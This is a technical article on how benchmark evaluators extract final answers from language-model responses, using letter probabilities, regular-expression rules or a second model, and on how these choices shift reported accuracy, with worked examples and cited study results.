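# Using a language model to extract final answers before scoring, and how extraction choices bias benchmark results

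## Why a score depends on how the answer is found

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure what a language model can do. Each question has an answer key, which is the answer counted as correct, and the model's score is usually the percentage of questions on which its answer matches the key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, gathered from practice exams and similar sources. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Its options are A (75), B (76), C (22) and D (23), and the key is B.

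Models today rarely reply with just "B". They tend to restate the problem, work through it, give an answer and then explain it. Evaluators must therefore extract the answer before they can compare it with the key. Often they use a short search pattern, but many recent evaluations use a second language model whose only job is to copy out the final answer. The choice of extraction method can change the score a good deal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one stored set of responses with three different patterns and got accuracies from about 55% to 90%.

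### From question to score

Verma describes the process as a chain: prompt, generated text, extractor, normalised answer, score. The prompt contains the question and usually some instructions about how to answer. The generated text is everything the model produces for that question. The extractor turns this text into a short answer, such as a letter or a number. Normalisation removes differences of form that should not matter. A model might write the same amount as 18, $18 or 18.0, and a character-by-character comparison would accept only one of these. The last step compares the normalised answer with the answer key and marks the item right or wrong.

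An extractor should recover the intended answer, which is the one a careful human reader would say the response gives. Ideally, a program would check directly whether the response means the same thing as the answer key. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains that this is hard because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings match are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. The paper calls this the Key Problem. Multiple choice is the most common way around it because a simple program can mark answers from a short list of options, but the evaluator must first determine which option the model picked.

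### Letter probabilities and generated text

The older way of settling this needs no response at all. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues used those probabilities directly. Their prompts end with "Answer:", and at that point they compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's prediction:

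prediction = the letter c in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(c | question, options, "Answer:")

A variant scores the wording of each option instead of its letter, by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favors short options, so evaluators often divide by length to compensate. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, does this for its three options per question. The choice of probability method also affects the score. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on easy school science questions, and it scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When they listed the options and compared letters, it scored 26.5%, roughly what guessing would give, because it could not express the knowledge it had as a letter.

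The other way is to let the model write a response and then find the answer in it. Evaluators adopted this approach mainly because of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so written working can change the answer that follows. A letter probability taken straight after "Answer:" reflects the model's choice before it has written any working. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, therefore used chain-of-thought prompts and searched the resulting text for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that chain-of-thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

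A second reason is that many companies sell the use of their models through an interface that returns text but not probabilities. Microsoft, for example, lists token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its service. Evaluators have to score such models from their text, so some use both methods in one study. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks options by probability for open models and uses generated text for closed ones.

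That mixture matters because the two methods often disagree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the option each model went on to choose in its written answer. Chat models often open with a word such as "Sure" or refuse to answer, and then the probabilities at the first position are a poor guide to what comes later. On MMLU, the two methods picked different answers for Llama2-7b-Chat on 51.4% of questions, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by text and 34.9% when scored by first letter. The mismatch was much smaller for the larger Llama model, at 13.2%.

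It has not gone away. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran eight open models through both methods on a large cybersecurity benchmark, RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by letter probability and 45.7% by generated text. Qwen3.6 went the other way, with 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by text. On a second benchmark, the 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 did better by probability, 80% against 57%. So there is no fixed correction that would convert one kind of score into the other, even for a single model. (Most of the gaps on RedSage-Bench were only a few points. Gemma-4's low text score also depends on the search pattern that produced it, so some of that gap is itself an extraction effect.)

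Verma's measurements help explain the extreme cases. With one model and one sample of MMLU questions, three set-ups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. Two of them used generated text, and one used probabilities with a plain prompt. A fourth set-up scored 21.1%. It wrapped the question in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that a chat model expects around a user's message, and then took letter probabilities at the first position. According to Verma, the template did not reliably put the answer letter where the scorer looked for it. Letter probabilities with a chat template also scored lower than generated text on two other models, by 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 points on a Mistral model.

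Biderman and colleagues point out that letter probabilities can still rank small models and models not trained to follow instructions, whose written answers would be messy. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses them to measure reasoning separately from the ability to follow a format. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found that standard option scoring improves with model size much as written answers do, which gives some support for treating the two methods as related. When they instead turned each option into a stand-alone statement and checked which one the model gave the highest probability, accuracy rose only slowly with size across 95 models.

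### Accuracy belongs to a model and an extractor together

Once the answer has to come out of text, the score has two inputs. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put this in a formula. Let f be the model and s the extractor. For item i, the model produces a response tᵢ, the extractor returns s(tᵢ), and the key is aᵢ. With N items in the benchmark,

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) × (number of items for which s(tᵢ) = aᵢ)

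Acc(f, s) is the share of items on which extractor s, applied to model f's response, returns the answer in the key. If the extractor returns nothing, the item counts as wrong. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models cope with compressed language, states this convention explicitly, though some benchmarks exclude such items from the total. A results table that lists only "accuracy" for each model omits which extractor was used.

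### One response, four extractors

An invented example shows what the s can do. Suppose an item reads: "A school buys 14 boxes of pencils, with 12 pencils in each box. Thirty of the pencils are broken. How many usable pencils does the school have?" The key is 138. A model responds:

> Great question, let's work through it! Fourteen boxes of 12 pencils make 168 pencils, so the answer is 168. Wait, I forgot the broken ones. Taking those away leaves 138 usable pencils. By the way, shared among 23 pupils that would be 6 each.

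Any careful reader would say that the intended answer is 138. The model proposed 168, withdrew it, settled on 138 and then added a remark that nobody had asked for. Now apply four extractors. Three are text rules, that is, fixed patterns. The fourth is an LLM extractor, a second language model that receives the question and the response with an instruction to copy out the final answer. (A real instruction of this kind, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), asks for the answer letter and allows the extractor an output of at most four tokens.)

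| Extractor | Returns | If the key is 138 | If the key is 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number after "Answer:" | nothing | wrong (missed credit) | wrong |
| First number after "the answer is" | 168 | wrong (missed credit) | right (false credit) |
| Last number in the response | 6 | wrong (missed credit) | wrong |
| LLM extractor that does its job | 138 | right | wrong |

When the answer key is 138, all three text rules produce missed credit, meaning that the scorer marks the response wrong although the intended answer is correct. The strict rule searches for a label that the model never wrote, the phrase rule extracts the answer that the model took back, and the last-number rule extracts the pupils' share.

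The last column shows the opposite error. Suppose the question had asked how many pencils the school bought, including broken ones, and the model had misread it and written the same response. The key would be 168, so the intended answer of 138 would be wrong. The phrase rule would still return 168, and the scorer would mark the response correct. This error is false credit, in which a response scores as correct although its intended answer is wrong or absent.

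The example puts text rules at a disadvantage. If the prompt had demanded a last line of the form "Answer: 138" and the model had complied, the strict rule would have extracted the answer correctly at no cost. An LLM extractor can also give a response false credit in a way that no pattern can. Given the original question and a response that stopped at 168, it might subtract the broken pencils itself and return 138.

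On one security benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that a model often began its responses by repeating the list of options, while the extractor took the first option letter it found. For a question whose correct answer was B, the extractor returned A because A came first in the repeated list. On another benchmark, all 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 failed because of a limit on output length. The evaluation program stored the error messages as responses, searched them for the letters A to D, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%, all of it false credit. With a workable limit, the model scored 81.4%.

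The two errors pull the score in opposite directions. Write h for a careful human reader who acts as the extractor, so that Acc(f, h) is the accuracy of the intended answers. Then

Acc(f, s) = Acc(f, h) − (share of items with missed credit) + (share of items with false credit)

An extractor that wrongly marks 5% of responses correct and another 5% incorrect would report the right total while misjudging one response in ten. Agreement on the total is therefore weak evidence that an extractor works, and people need to read the responses to check it. Molfese and colleagues did this for 1,000 responses from five fairly small models. Their four annotators, who could also record that a response had no valid answer, agreed almost perfectly on a shared subset, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 98.5 out of 100. This suggests that people can consistently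 identify the intended answer, at least for multiple-choice questions.

Evaluators have three broad options: text rules, an LLM extractor, or no separate extractor, for instance using letter probabilities or asking a model to judge the whole response against the key. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses an LLM extractor on all its benchmarks, on the grounds that reasoning models frequently ignore the requested answer format. Others prefer a rule that anyone can inspect and rerun. The approaches differ in which answer they count when a response gives several, whether an LLM extractor copies the model's answer or supplies its own, and whether a response with no readable answer counts as wrong. They also differ in how evenly their errors fall across models, and if the errors are uneven, the choice of extractor can change which of two models scores higher.

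## The case for fixed text rules

Most evaluation software extracts answers with text rules, as Yu, Zheng and colleagues noted in *xFinder* (2024). Programmers write these rules as regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text, such as "the word Answer, then a colon, then one letter from A to D". Searching thousands of responses for a pattern like this takes moments on a laptop and costs nothing, whereas Yu and colleagues paid $5.06 to have GPT-4 extract answers from 800 responses.

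Fixed text rules are cheaper than LLM extractors, but their greater advantage is probably reproducibility. A pattern always extracts the same string from the same response, whereas the company behind an LLM extractor can update or withdraw it. Researchers can also print the pattern in a paper, where readers can check it by eye. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, the rule is part of the benchmark's settings file. *Your First Task*, the program's guide for contributors, tells them to give each benchmark a version number and raise it after any breaking change, so researchers can identify the exact rule behind a published score.

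A pattern also only matches text, so it cannot complete an unfinished calculation as an LLM extractor might. This matters most in studies that alter a model's reasoning. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) presents a method that edits a model's stored internal state to push it towards step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tried an LLM extractor but judged that it made the evaluation unreliable when steering changed the reasoning without correcting the final answer, so they used 12 regular expressions instead.

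### Format as part of the test

Another argument for text rules is that a model should put its answer where the instructions say. Verma argues for a very strict rule in another book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), about training models by reinforcement learning. The prompt and an earlier round of training both teach the model to write its final answer as `\boxed{42}`. The extractor then returns the contents of the box, or nothing if the box is missing or malformed. A separate program compares mathematical expressions written in different forms, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

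The strict rule has the advantage of failing visibly. A rule that takes the last number in the text finds something in nearly every response, including those that stopped in the middle of a calculation, so its extraction rate is close to 100% even when much of what it extracts is wrong. A boxed-only rule has a lower extraction rate, and the shortfall tells the evaluator how many responses were cut off or badly formed. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation that cut the model's reasoning off at 512 tokens and then fell back on a loose pattern. The repaired version switched the reasoning off, allowed longer responses and accepted only boxed answers. It showed that the model had already nearly mastered the task and that an apparent one-point improvement was noise. (Several things changed at once, so the extractor's share of the difference is unknown.)

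Some developers treat formatting as a skill worth measuring. In the scoring code published by Oumi, a platform for training models, a comment on the strict rule reads "this also tests the formatting of the model". This view has some merit, because software that uses a model's output needs the answer in an agreed place. Yu and colleagues object that a benchmark should measure knowledge and reasoning, and that a correct answer in an unexpected format should not count as an error.

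The case for a fixed rule is stronger when the prompt asks for the format the rule searches for. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a study of how models choose their next token, told each model to end its response with "The final answer is" and the answer, and searched only for that phrase. A model that ignores such an instruction has made some kind of mistake. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, describes a similar approach. The software extracts the last boxed answer by default because its default prompt asks for one, and users who change the prompt can supply a pattern to match. If the prompt doesn't specify the format, a low score under a strict rule is weak evidence about the model's ability to follow instructions.

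### Two rules for the same benchmark

GSM8K is a benchmark of elementary-school word problems, with 1,319 questions in its test set. Its reference solutions mark the final number with four hash signs, as in `#### 42`. lm-evaluation-harness supplies two extraction rules for it. Strict-match requires the hash signs followed by a number, while flexible-extract takes the last number anywhere in the response.

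Oumi's code shows how a strict rule of this kind looks:

`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The pattern requires four hash signs and a space, allows a minus sign, and then captures an unbroken run of digits, points and commas. It fails if a dollar sign follows the space. If a full stop follows the number, the pattern captures that too, and normalisation has to remove it.

| End of the response | Strict-match | Flexible-extract |
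|---|---|---|
| `#### 594` | 594 | 594 |
| `#### 594`, then "Confidence: 95%" on a new line | 594 | 95 |
| `#### $21` | nothing | 21 |
| "The answer is 42." | nothing | 42 |
| "She has 42 dollars left for the next 3 weeks." | nothing | 3 |
| "14 boxes of 12 make 168, and then" (cut off) | nothing | 168 |

The confidence line and the dollar sign come from real responses in *vSkipper* (2026), which speeds up a model by skipping some of its layers. The researchers tested how much accuracy the model lost as a result. Their modified model added a confidence figure after its answer, and flexible-extract extracted that figure as the answer. The original model often wrote a dollar sign or something else that strict-match does not accept, so strict-match extracted no usable answer from 271 of its 1,319 responses. As a result, flexible-extract scored the modified model 5.53 points below the original,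 while strict-match scored it 5.31 points above.

*zip2zip++* (2026), a study of how to compress a model's text into fewer tokens, found that either the strict rule or the flexible rule, which takes the last number, can give the higher score, depending on the model. Phi-3.5-mini, without compression, scored 37% under the strict rule and 75% under the flexible one. A larger model with 14 billion parameters scored 66% under the strict rule and 49% under the flexible one, because the flexible rule failed on 275 of its responses.

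*zip2zip++* and *vSkipper* both take the number after the hash signs when there is one, and the last number in the response otherwise. In *zip2zip++*, this rule raised the larger model's score from 49% to 70% and changed no other score by more than half a point. In *vSkipper*, strict-match found a wrong number and flexible-extract found the right one in at most 0.61% of responses. The combined rule looks like the best of the simple options for GSM8K, but it hides failures that Verma wants to keep visible, since a response that breaks off will usually contain some number.

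Seemingly harmless details can matter too. The training toolkit XTuner has the same pair of strict and flexible rules but searches only the last 300 characters of a response, because long searches are slow and the answer usually comes at the end. If a model gives its answer and then explains it for two paragraphs, the search misses the answer.

### Ordered lists of patterns

The combined rule is a short version of a common design, in which the extractor tries a list of patterns in order, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first match. For GSM8K, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, uses a list that includes hash signs, "ANSWER:" and "answer is", in that order, and takes a number from the end of the text if no pattern matches. The report gives a strict score, which requires an exact match after extraction, and a loose score, which only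 requires one string to contain the other. It relies on the loose score because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly on the strict one. That may be fairer to Gemma, but it lets a key of 12 match an answer of 112. It also means that the evaluators chose the rule after seeing its effect on the scores, which a fixed rule is supposed to prevent.

Multiple-choice questions call for different patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* publishes a list of five, which the program applies without regard to capitals:

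1. "Answer" or "correct answer", then a colon or space, then a letter
2. a check mark and "answer", then a letter
3. "the answer is", then a letter
4. a letter and a closing bracket alone on the last line
5. a letter and a full stop at the start of a line

If all five fail, a last step collects every letter that follows "answer" or "correct" and returns the final one.

"Answer: C" matches at step 1, a last line containing only "C)" matches at step 4, and "C. Mitochondria" matches at step 5. "It must be the mitochondria" doesn't match at any step. If a response copies out the options and then says "I'd go with C", step 5 returns A because the first line of the copied list starts with "A."

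The published list extracts the wrong letter even from a simple response like "The answer is C". Step 1 accepts any letter after "answer" and a space, so it returns "i", the first letter of "is", and the search never reaches step 3. This may not have affected the study's scores, because an LLM extractor also processed every response and its result took precedence. But a reader can find the fault in a minute just by reading the printed pattern, which isn't possible with an LLM extractor.

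The fallback used when no pattern matches deserves as much attention as the patterns themselves. *MMLU-Pro* searches for "answer is" and then "Answer:", and if both fail, it picks an option at random. With ten options, this marks about one in ten of these responses correct by chance. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, quotes a fallback pattern from MMLU-Pro that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The pronoun "I" matches this pattern, so a response that ends "this is as far as I got" is scored as choosing option I.

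No list of patterns covers everything a model might write. *LEMON* (2026), a benchmark on instructional videos, sorts responses into seven forms. Fixed rules handle six, from a bare "A" to "the correct answer is D", and a language model handles the seventh, free sentences that begin "I think". *KV Cache Steering* supplemented its 12 patterns with a search for the exact wording of an option, but still reports that extraction errors were common.

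### How far the choice of rule moves a score

Verma isolated the effect of the extraction rule. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions once, and Verma scored the same responses with three rules. Because only the rule changed, the whole 35.78-point spread in scores comes from extraction.

| Rule | Correct | Accuracy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
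| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% | can pick up a number that follows the answer |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% | misses answers that are not at the marker |
| Loose phrases and equals signs | 720 | 54.59% | picks up intermediate arithmetic |

The strict rule missed 33 items that the last-number rule got right. Some responses went on after the marker or gave their final value later, in text the strict rule does not search. The loose rule did far worse, although it was meant to be more forgiving. It searches for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and uses the last number only if it finds none of these. Worked solutions contain many equals signs, so the rule often returned the result of an earlier step instead of the last number, which would have been correct.

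Verma warns against concluding that the last number is always the best choice, and the *vSkipper* responses support this warning. The test also had no human labels, so it does not show directly which rule came closest to the intended answers. But extracting the wrong number from a correct response usually lowers the score, and a wrong number taken from an incorrect response will rarely match the answer key by chance. The highest of the three scores is therefore probably the most accurate on numerical questions.

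Yu and colleagues found an even wider spread when they copied the text rules from three programs that other evaluators rely on and kept the prompts and other settings the same. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3% with the rules from lm-evaluation-harness, 77.0% with those from OpenCompass and 2.2% with those from UltraEval. They do not explain the 2.2%, but the other two scores make it implausible as a measure of the model's arithmetic. The best set of rules came within 0.1 points of the total from their own trained extractor, which was 80.2%.

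That close agreement did not hold everywhere. When Yu and colleagues also compared extracted answers with human labels, the lm-evaluation-harness rules recovered the labelled answer in 75.0% of mathematics responses in one collection and 20.9% in another. They attribute the drop to prompts, saying that only the first collection's prompts told models how to phrase the final answer. But their appendix lists those prompts without that instruction, and the questions and some of the models also differ between the collections, so it is hard to say how much the prompts contributed.

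Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested extraction rules on models that write long reasoning before they answer. Their GSM8K results, in percent, include scores from the two rules in lm-evaluation-harness and from a broader rule of their own, which accepts many variants of "the answer is X" and takes the last match. The final column uses a different prompt, which tells the model how to present its answer.

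| Model | Strict-match | Flexible-extract | Broad "answer is" rule | Instructed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 33.3 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.7 | 33.5 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 19.3 | 91.9 | 88.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.0 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 85.8 |

For Qwen3-32B, the rise from 3.3% to 93.5% combines two effects, because the new prompt changed both the responses and the rule. The broad rule reached 89.6% without a new prompt, so a better pattern could recover most of the lost credit. Instructions did not help every model, as R1-Llama-8B scored 54.8% with the instructed format but 69.2% with flexible-extract.

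A strict rule gave Qwen3-8B 87.87% in Verma's test but 1.7% in Jo and colleagues' test. Jo and colleagues ran the model in its reasoning mode, with prompt templates from lm-evaluation-harness, and it evidently seldom wrote answers in the form that the rule requires. How well a strict rule works therefore depends on the prompt and the model, and a rule that worked well last year may fail on a new model without any change to the code. Jo and colleagues conclude that evaluators would have to tune rules for every model and benchmark, which makes results harder to reproduce. Evaluators may not always have to do the benchmark tuning themselves, though. On MMLU-Pro, the rule that lm-evaluation-harness supplies for that benchmark gave Qwen3-32B 72.1%, higher than any of the rules Jo and colleagues had prepared for ordinary MMLU.

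### A simple rule against trained classifiers

A natural next step is to train a small model to match responses to options. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, presented at a student workshop of the computational linguistics conference EACL, and were surprised that their baseline rule performed best. The rule splits each option into its parts, such as "3" and "sometimes", and picks the option with the largest share of its parts in the response. If there is a tie or no match, the rule returns no answer.

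The researchers tested the rule on about 2,000 responses that people had labelled, from a personality questionnaire, the science benchmark ARC and a modified MMLU-Pro. It agreed with the labels on 96%, 90% and 74% of responses respectively. The highest scores from trained classifiers in the main comparison were 90%, 88% and 65%, and those classifiers took far longer to run. Among later variants, one matched the rule on the questionnaire and another reached 73% on MMLU-Pro, but none beat it on any of the three.

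This is good evidence that a more complex method does not automatically improve extraction. It is much weaker evidence about LLM extractors, because the study did not test one. The classifiers were small, with at most 125 million parameters, and were trained mostly on artificial responses built from the questionnaire's own options. The labelling instructions also favored word matching. Annotators had to mark a response as having no valid answer if it paraphrased an option without giving its number or letter, even though a human reader might well have recognized the option. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that more lenient labels could have helped the trained models.

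Even on these terms, the rule misread about a quarter of the MMLU-Pro responses, a large share for a benchmark where a few points can separate two models. Its accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On the questionnaire, it was 100% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for Zephyr 7B, a small open model whose responses were the longest in that set. None of the responses were long by current standards. The model with the longest responses averaged 86 tokens, while Jo and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 4,096 tokens and some still reached the limit.

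## The case for a second model as extractor

Evaluators who prefer an LLM extractor argue that if a benchmark measures knowledge, a model that picks the right option should get credit whether it ends with "Answer: C" or names the option in the middle of a sentence. No list of patterns covers every wording, so they conclude that only something that can interpret ordinary language will find the answer reliably.

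An invented example illustrates the problem. A question asks which part of a cell supplies most of its energy, and the options are A (nucleus), B (ribosome), C (mitochondrion) and D (Golgi apparatus). A model responds:

> B is tempting because ribosomes are always busy, but they build proteins. The energy comes from the mitochondria. Shall I explain how?

The intended answer is C, but the letter C never appears on its own. A rule that searches for a standalone option letter returns B, which the model rejected. Searching for the exact wording of an option also returns B, because "ribosomes" contains "ribosome" but "mitochondria" does not contain "mitochondrion". A programmer could patch both rules in a few minutes, but the next response would use different words.

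Yu and colleagues point out that text rules also fail on responses that ignore the question. A good LLM extractor can label such a response as having no answer.

### What the extractor receives and returns

The evaluator gives the extractor the model's response, the options, and usually the question, but not the answer key. If a response discussed all four options and committed to none, an extractor that had seen the key could pick out the sentence about the correct option and give the model credit it had not earned.

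The extractor needs the options to turn "the mitochondria" into C. Whether it also needs the question is less clear. An answer such as "He'll be 30 by then" makes sense only alongside the question, which Yu and colleagues include. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models understand text shown as an image, bases extraction on only the response and the options. Leaving out the question makes it harder for the extractor to work out its own answer.

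The extractor returns only the final answer from a response, or a fixed phrase such as "no valid answer" if there isn't one.

After the model extracts an answer, an ordinary program scores it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compares models' programming interfaces with the chat products built on them, describes this step in detail. The program first checks that the returned letter is one the benchmark uses, which for the two-option test WinoGrande means A or B. It then normalises any numbers in the extracted answer and the answer key, and compares the two. The extractor therefore never decides whether a response is correct, and a person can check its short outputs against the stored responses.

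This stage can still introduce errors. The study describes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on common misconceptions, as having options up to K, but its list of permitted letters stops at I. As described, the program would have discarded a correct answer of J. This can't have happened often, because the extractor found an answer in practically every TruthfulQA response.

### A sample prompt

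This illustrative prompt for multiple-choice questions combines features of several published ones:

1. You will see a question, its options and a response that another model wrote.
2. Copy out the final answer in the response. Do not solve the question or correct the response.
3. Skip greetings, working, explanations and comments on other options.
4. If the response describes an option without its letter, return the letter of that option.
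5. If the response replaces an earlier answer with a new one, return the new one.
6. If the response refuses, asks for clarification or never settles on an option, return NONE.
7. Return one letter or NONE, without any other text.

| Line | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The extractor treats the response as a message to itself and replies to "Shall I explain how?" |
| 2 | It solves the question and returns the right letter for a wrong response, which creates false credit. |
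| 3 | It returns B because the response opens with "B is tempting". |
| 4 | It returns "mitochondria", which does not match a key of C. |
| 5 | It returns an answer that the model withdrew, such as 168 in the pencil problem. |
| 6 | It guesses a letter for a refusal, and with four options about a quarter of such guesses earn credit. |
| 7 | It returns "The final answer is C.", and the evaluator needs a text rule after all. |

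Published prompts cover further cases. The prompt in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* instructs the extractor to return NONE if the model ranks several options, as in "C, D, A, B", and to ignore letters in menus, which a model may offer when it asks the user what to do next. Yu and colleagues' prompt first has the extractor check whether the response addresses the question.

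An extractor might not follow every instruction, and may solve the question despite line 2. Line 5 reflects a choice, because evaluators disagree about which answer should count when a response gives several.

### Extractors in use since 2023

*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of over 3,000 multiple-choice questions for models that accept images and text, was early in using language models to extract the chosen options. It did so because some of the tested models were poor at following instructions. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), which tested a prompting method on MMBench, describes ChatGPT as part of the benchmark's scoring procedure.

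Researchers still use extractors even though models have improved, so weak instruction-following is probably not the only reason for the practice. Liu and colleagues, who took some of their questions from MMBench, use a GPT-based extractor for models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their standard prompt asks for a single letter, but they found exact matching unreliable because responses can contain explanations and a few of the questions have open answers.

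Liu and colleagues' extractor maps each response to an option letter. When a question asks for an ordering, it also converts equivalent ways of writing the order into the required form. They tell it not to infer a missing answer or correct the model's reasoning. Refusals, error messages and responses without an identifiable answer count as wrong. The procedure looks sensible, but they don't name the GPT version, print the extraction prompt or report an error rate, so readers can't tell how well it worked.

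*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer from every response on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with text rules as a fallback. Across all its benchmarks, the study obtained a usable result for 101,977 of 102,048 responses (99.9%), but this rate does not measure whether the pipeline read the responses correctly. A manual check of 1,280 results agreed with the pipeline in 98.7% of cases. However, it covered mainly responses that the pipeline had scored as wrong or unreadable, so it could find correct answers that had been denied credit but few wrong answers that had received it.

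The order of the two steps matters. For BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, the study reversed the order, applying the text rules first and using the LLM extractor only when they found nothing. One of the printed rules accepts any line that starts with A, B or C, in upper or lower case. Read literally, it would take the first letter of "Because" as an answer, and the response would never reach the LLM extractor. The manual check found only one misread answer among 265 BBQ responses, so the printed rule may be an abbreviation of the real one.

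A fallback can also override a correct "no valid answer" output. The study gives two descriptions of what happens when GPT-4o-mini returns NONE. In one, the program drops the response from the scores, and in the other, it tries to extract an answer with the text rules. If a model refuses to answer but repeats the list of options, those rules could turn a correct NONE into an arbitrary letter. It seems safer to use the rules only when the LLM extractor fails to return anything, for instance because of a technical error.

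### xFinder, a model trained to extract answers

GPT-4o-mini is a general-purpose model that also works as an extractor. Yu and colleagues trained models specifically for extraction and called them xFinder. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

They began by defining what an extractor should find, which they call the "key answer". (Despite the name, it corresponds to the intended answer and not to the answer key.) The definition looks for a passage in the response that gives the final answer in one of these forms:

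- **Direct:** an option's letter, its position ("the first option") or its text.
- **Prompt wrapped:** a stock phrase with the option filled in, such as "the final answer is B".
- **Converted question wrapped:** the question turned into a statement. If the question asks for Mark's age in 10 years, the passage might be "Mark will be 30 years old in 10 years".

The key answer is the option that best matches this passage, or "[No valid answer]" if there is no such passage. When several passages qualify, the definition accepts only a single one that follows the model's reasoning. Text rules work well on stock phrases but much less well on questions turned into statements, because every question produces a different statement.

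Two examples from the training project show how the definition works. In one, the tested model had to classify the question "How tall is the Sears Building?" by the type of answer it calls for. The model chose "Location", although "Number" would fit a question about height. The human label was "Location", and xFinder returned the same, as an extractor should. In the other example, the question asked where to go for a grape, and the response listed all five options after "The answer is". The human label and xFinder's output were both "[No valid answer]", whereas a rule that takes the first option after that phrase would have returned "winery".

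#### The training data

The dataset contains 26,900 responses for training, 4,961 for testing and 4,482 for checking generalisation to new tasks. The answers to the questions are option letters, short texts, category labels or mathematical results. To get varied responses, Yu and colleagues used eight types of prompt, some of which included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4 labelled the training set by extracting each answer twice, with differently formatted prompts. People then relabelled all the mathematics questions and any other items on which the two results differed. For the other two sets, two people labelled every response, and the project team settled any disagreements. The generalisation set is the harder test because its 11 tasks do not appear in the training data. However, four of the eight models that wrote its responses also appear there, so it tests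 new questions better than new writing styles.

The researchers also added or removed options in half of the letter questions in the training data, and replaced a stock phrase with a less common one in some responses. This should make the extractor less dependent on there being four options or on the words "the answer is".

#### Accuracy on new tasks

Yu and colleagues trained 19 versions of xFinder, ranging from 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of responses in the generalisation set for which each extractor's answer matched the human label. xFinder-Qwen is the version with 500 million parameters, and xFinder-Llama is the one with 8 billion.

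| Extractor | Letters | Short texts | Category labels | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass rules | 77.5 | – | – | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| lm-evaluation-harness rules | 65.9 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 20.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 65.8 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

In the paper's main comparison, xFinder-Qwen scores 93.42% and the best set of text rules, from OpenCompass, scores 74.38%. The OpenCompass score covers only letter and mathematics answers, because the researchers did not score its rules on the other two kinds of answer. On letters and mathematics alone, xFinder-Qwen scores about 94.0%, so the gap is still nearly 20 points in this fairer comparison. Model size made little difference, as all 19 versions scored between 90.7% and 95.2%.

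GPT-4's result is evidence against using a general-purpose model as the extractor. GPT-4 did worse than the OpenCompass rules on both option letters and mathematics, even though it had supplied many of the labels used to train xFinder. Yu and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 struggles with varied responses. But part of the gap may come from labelling conventions. Annotators had to copy a short-text option exactly, including any full stop, and reject a response whose option letter and option text did not match. The GPT-4 prompt does not mention the second rule, but xFinder could learn it from training examples. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

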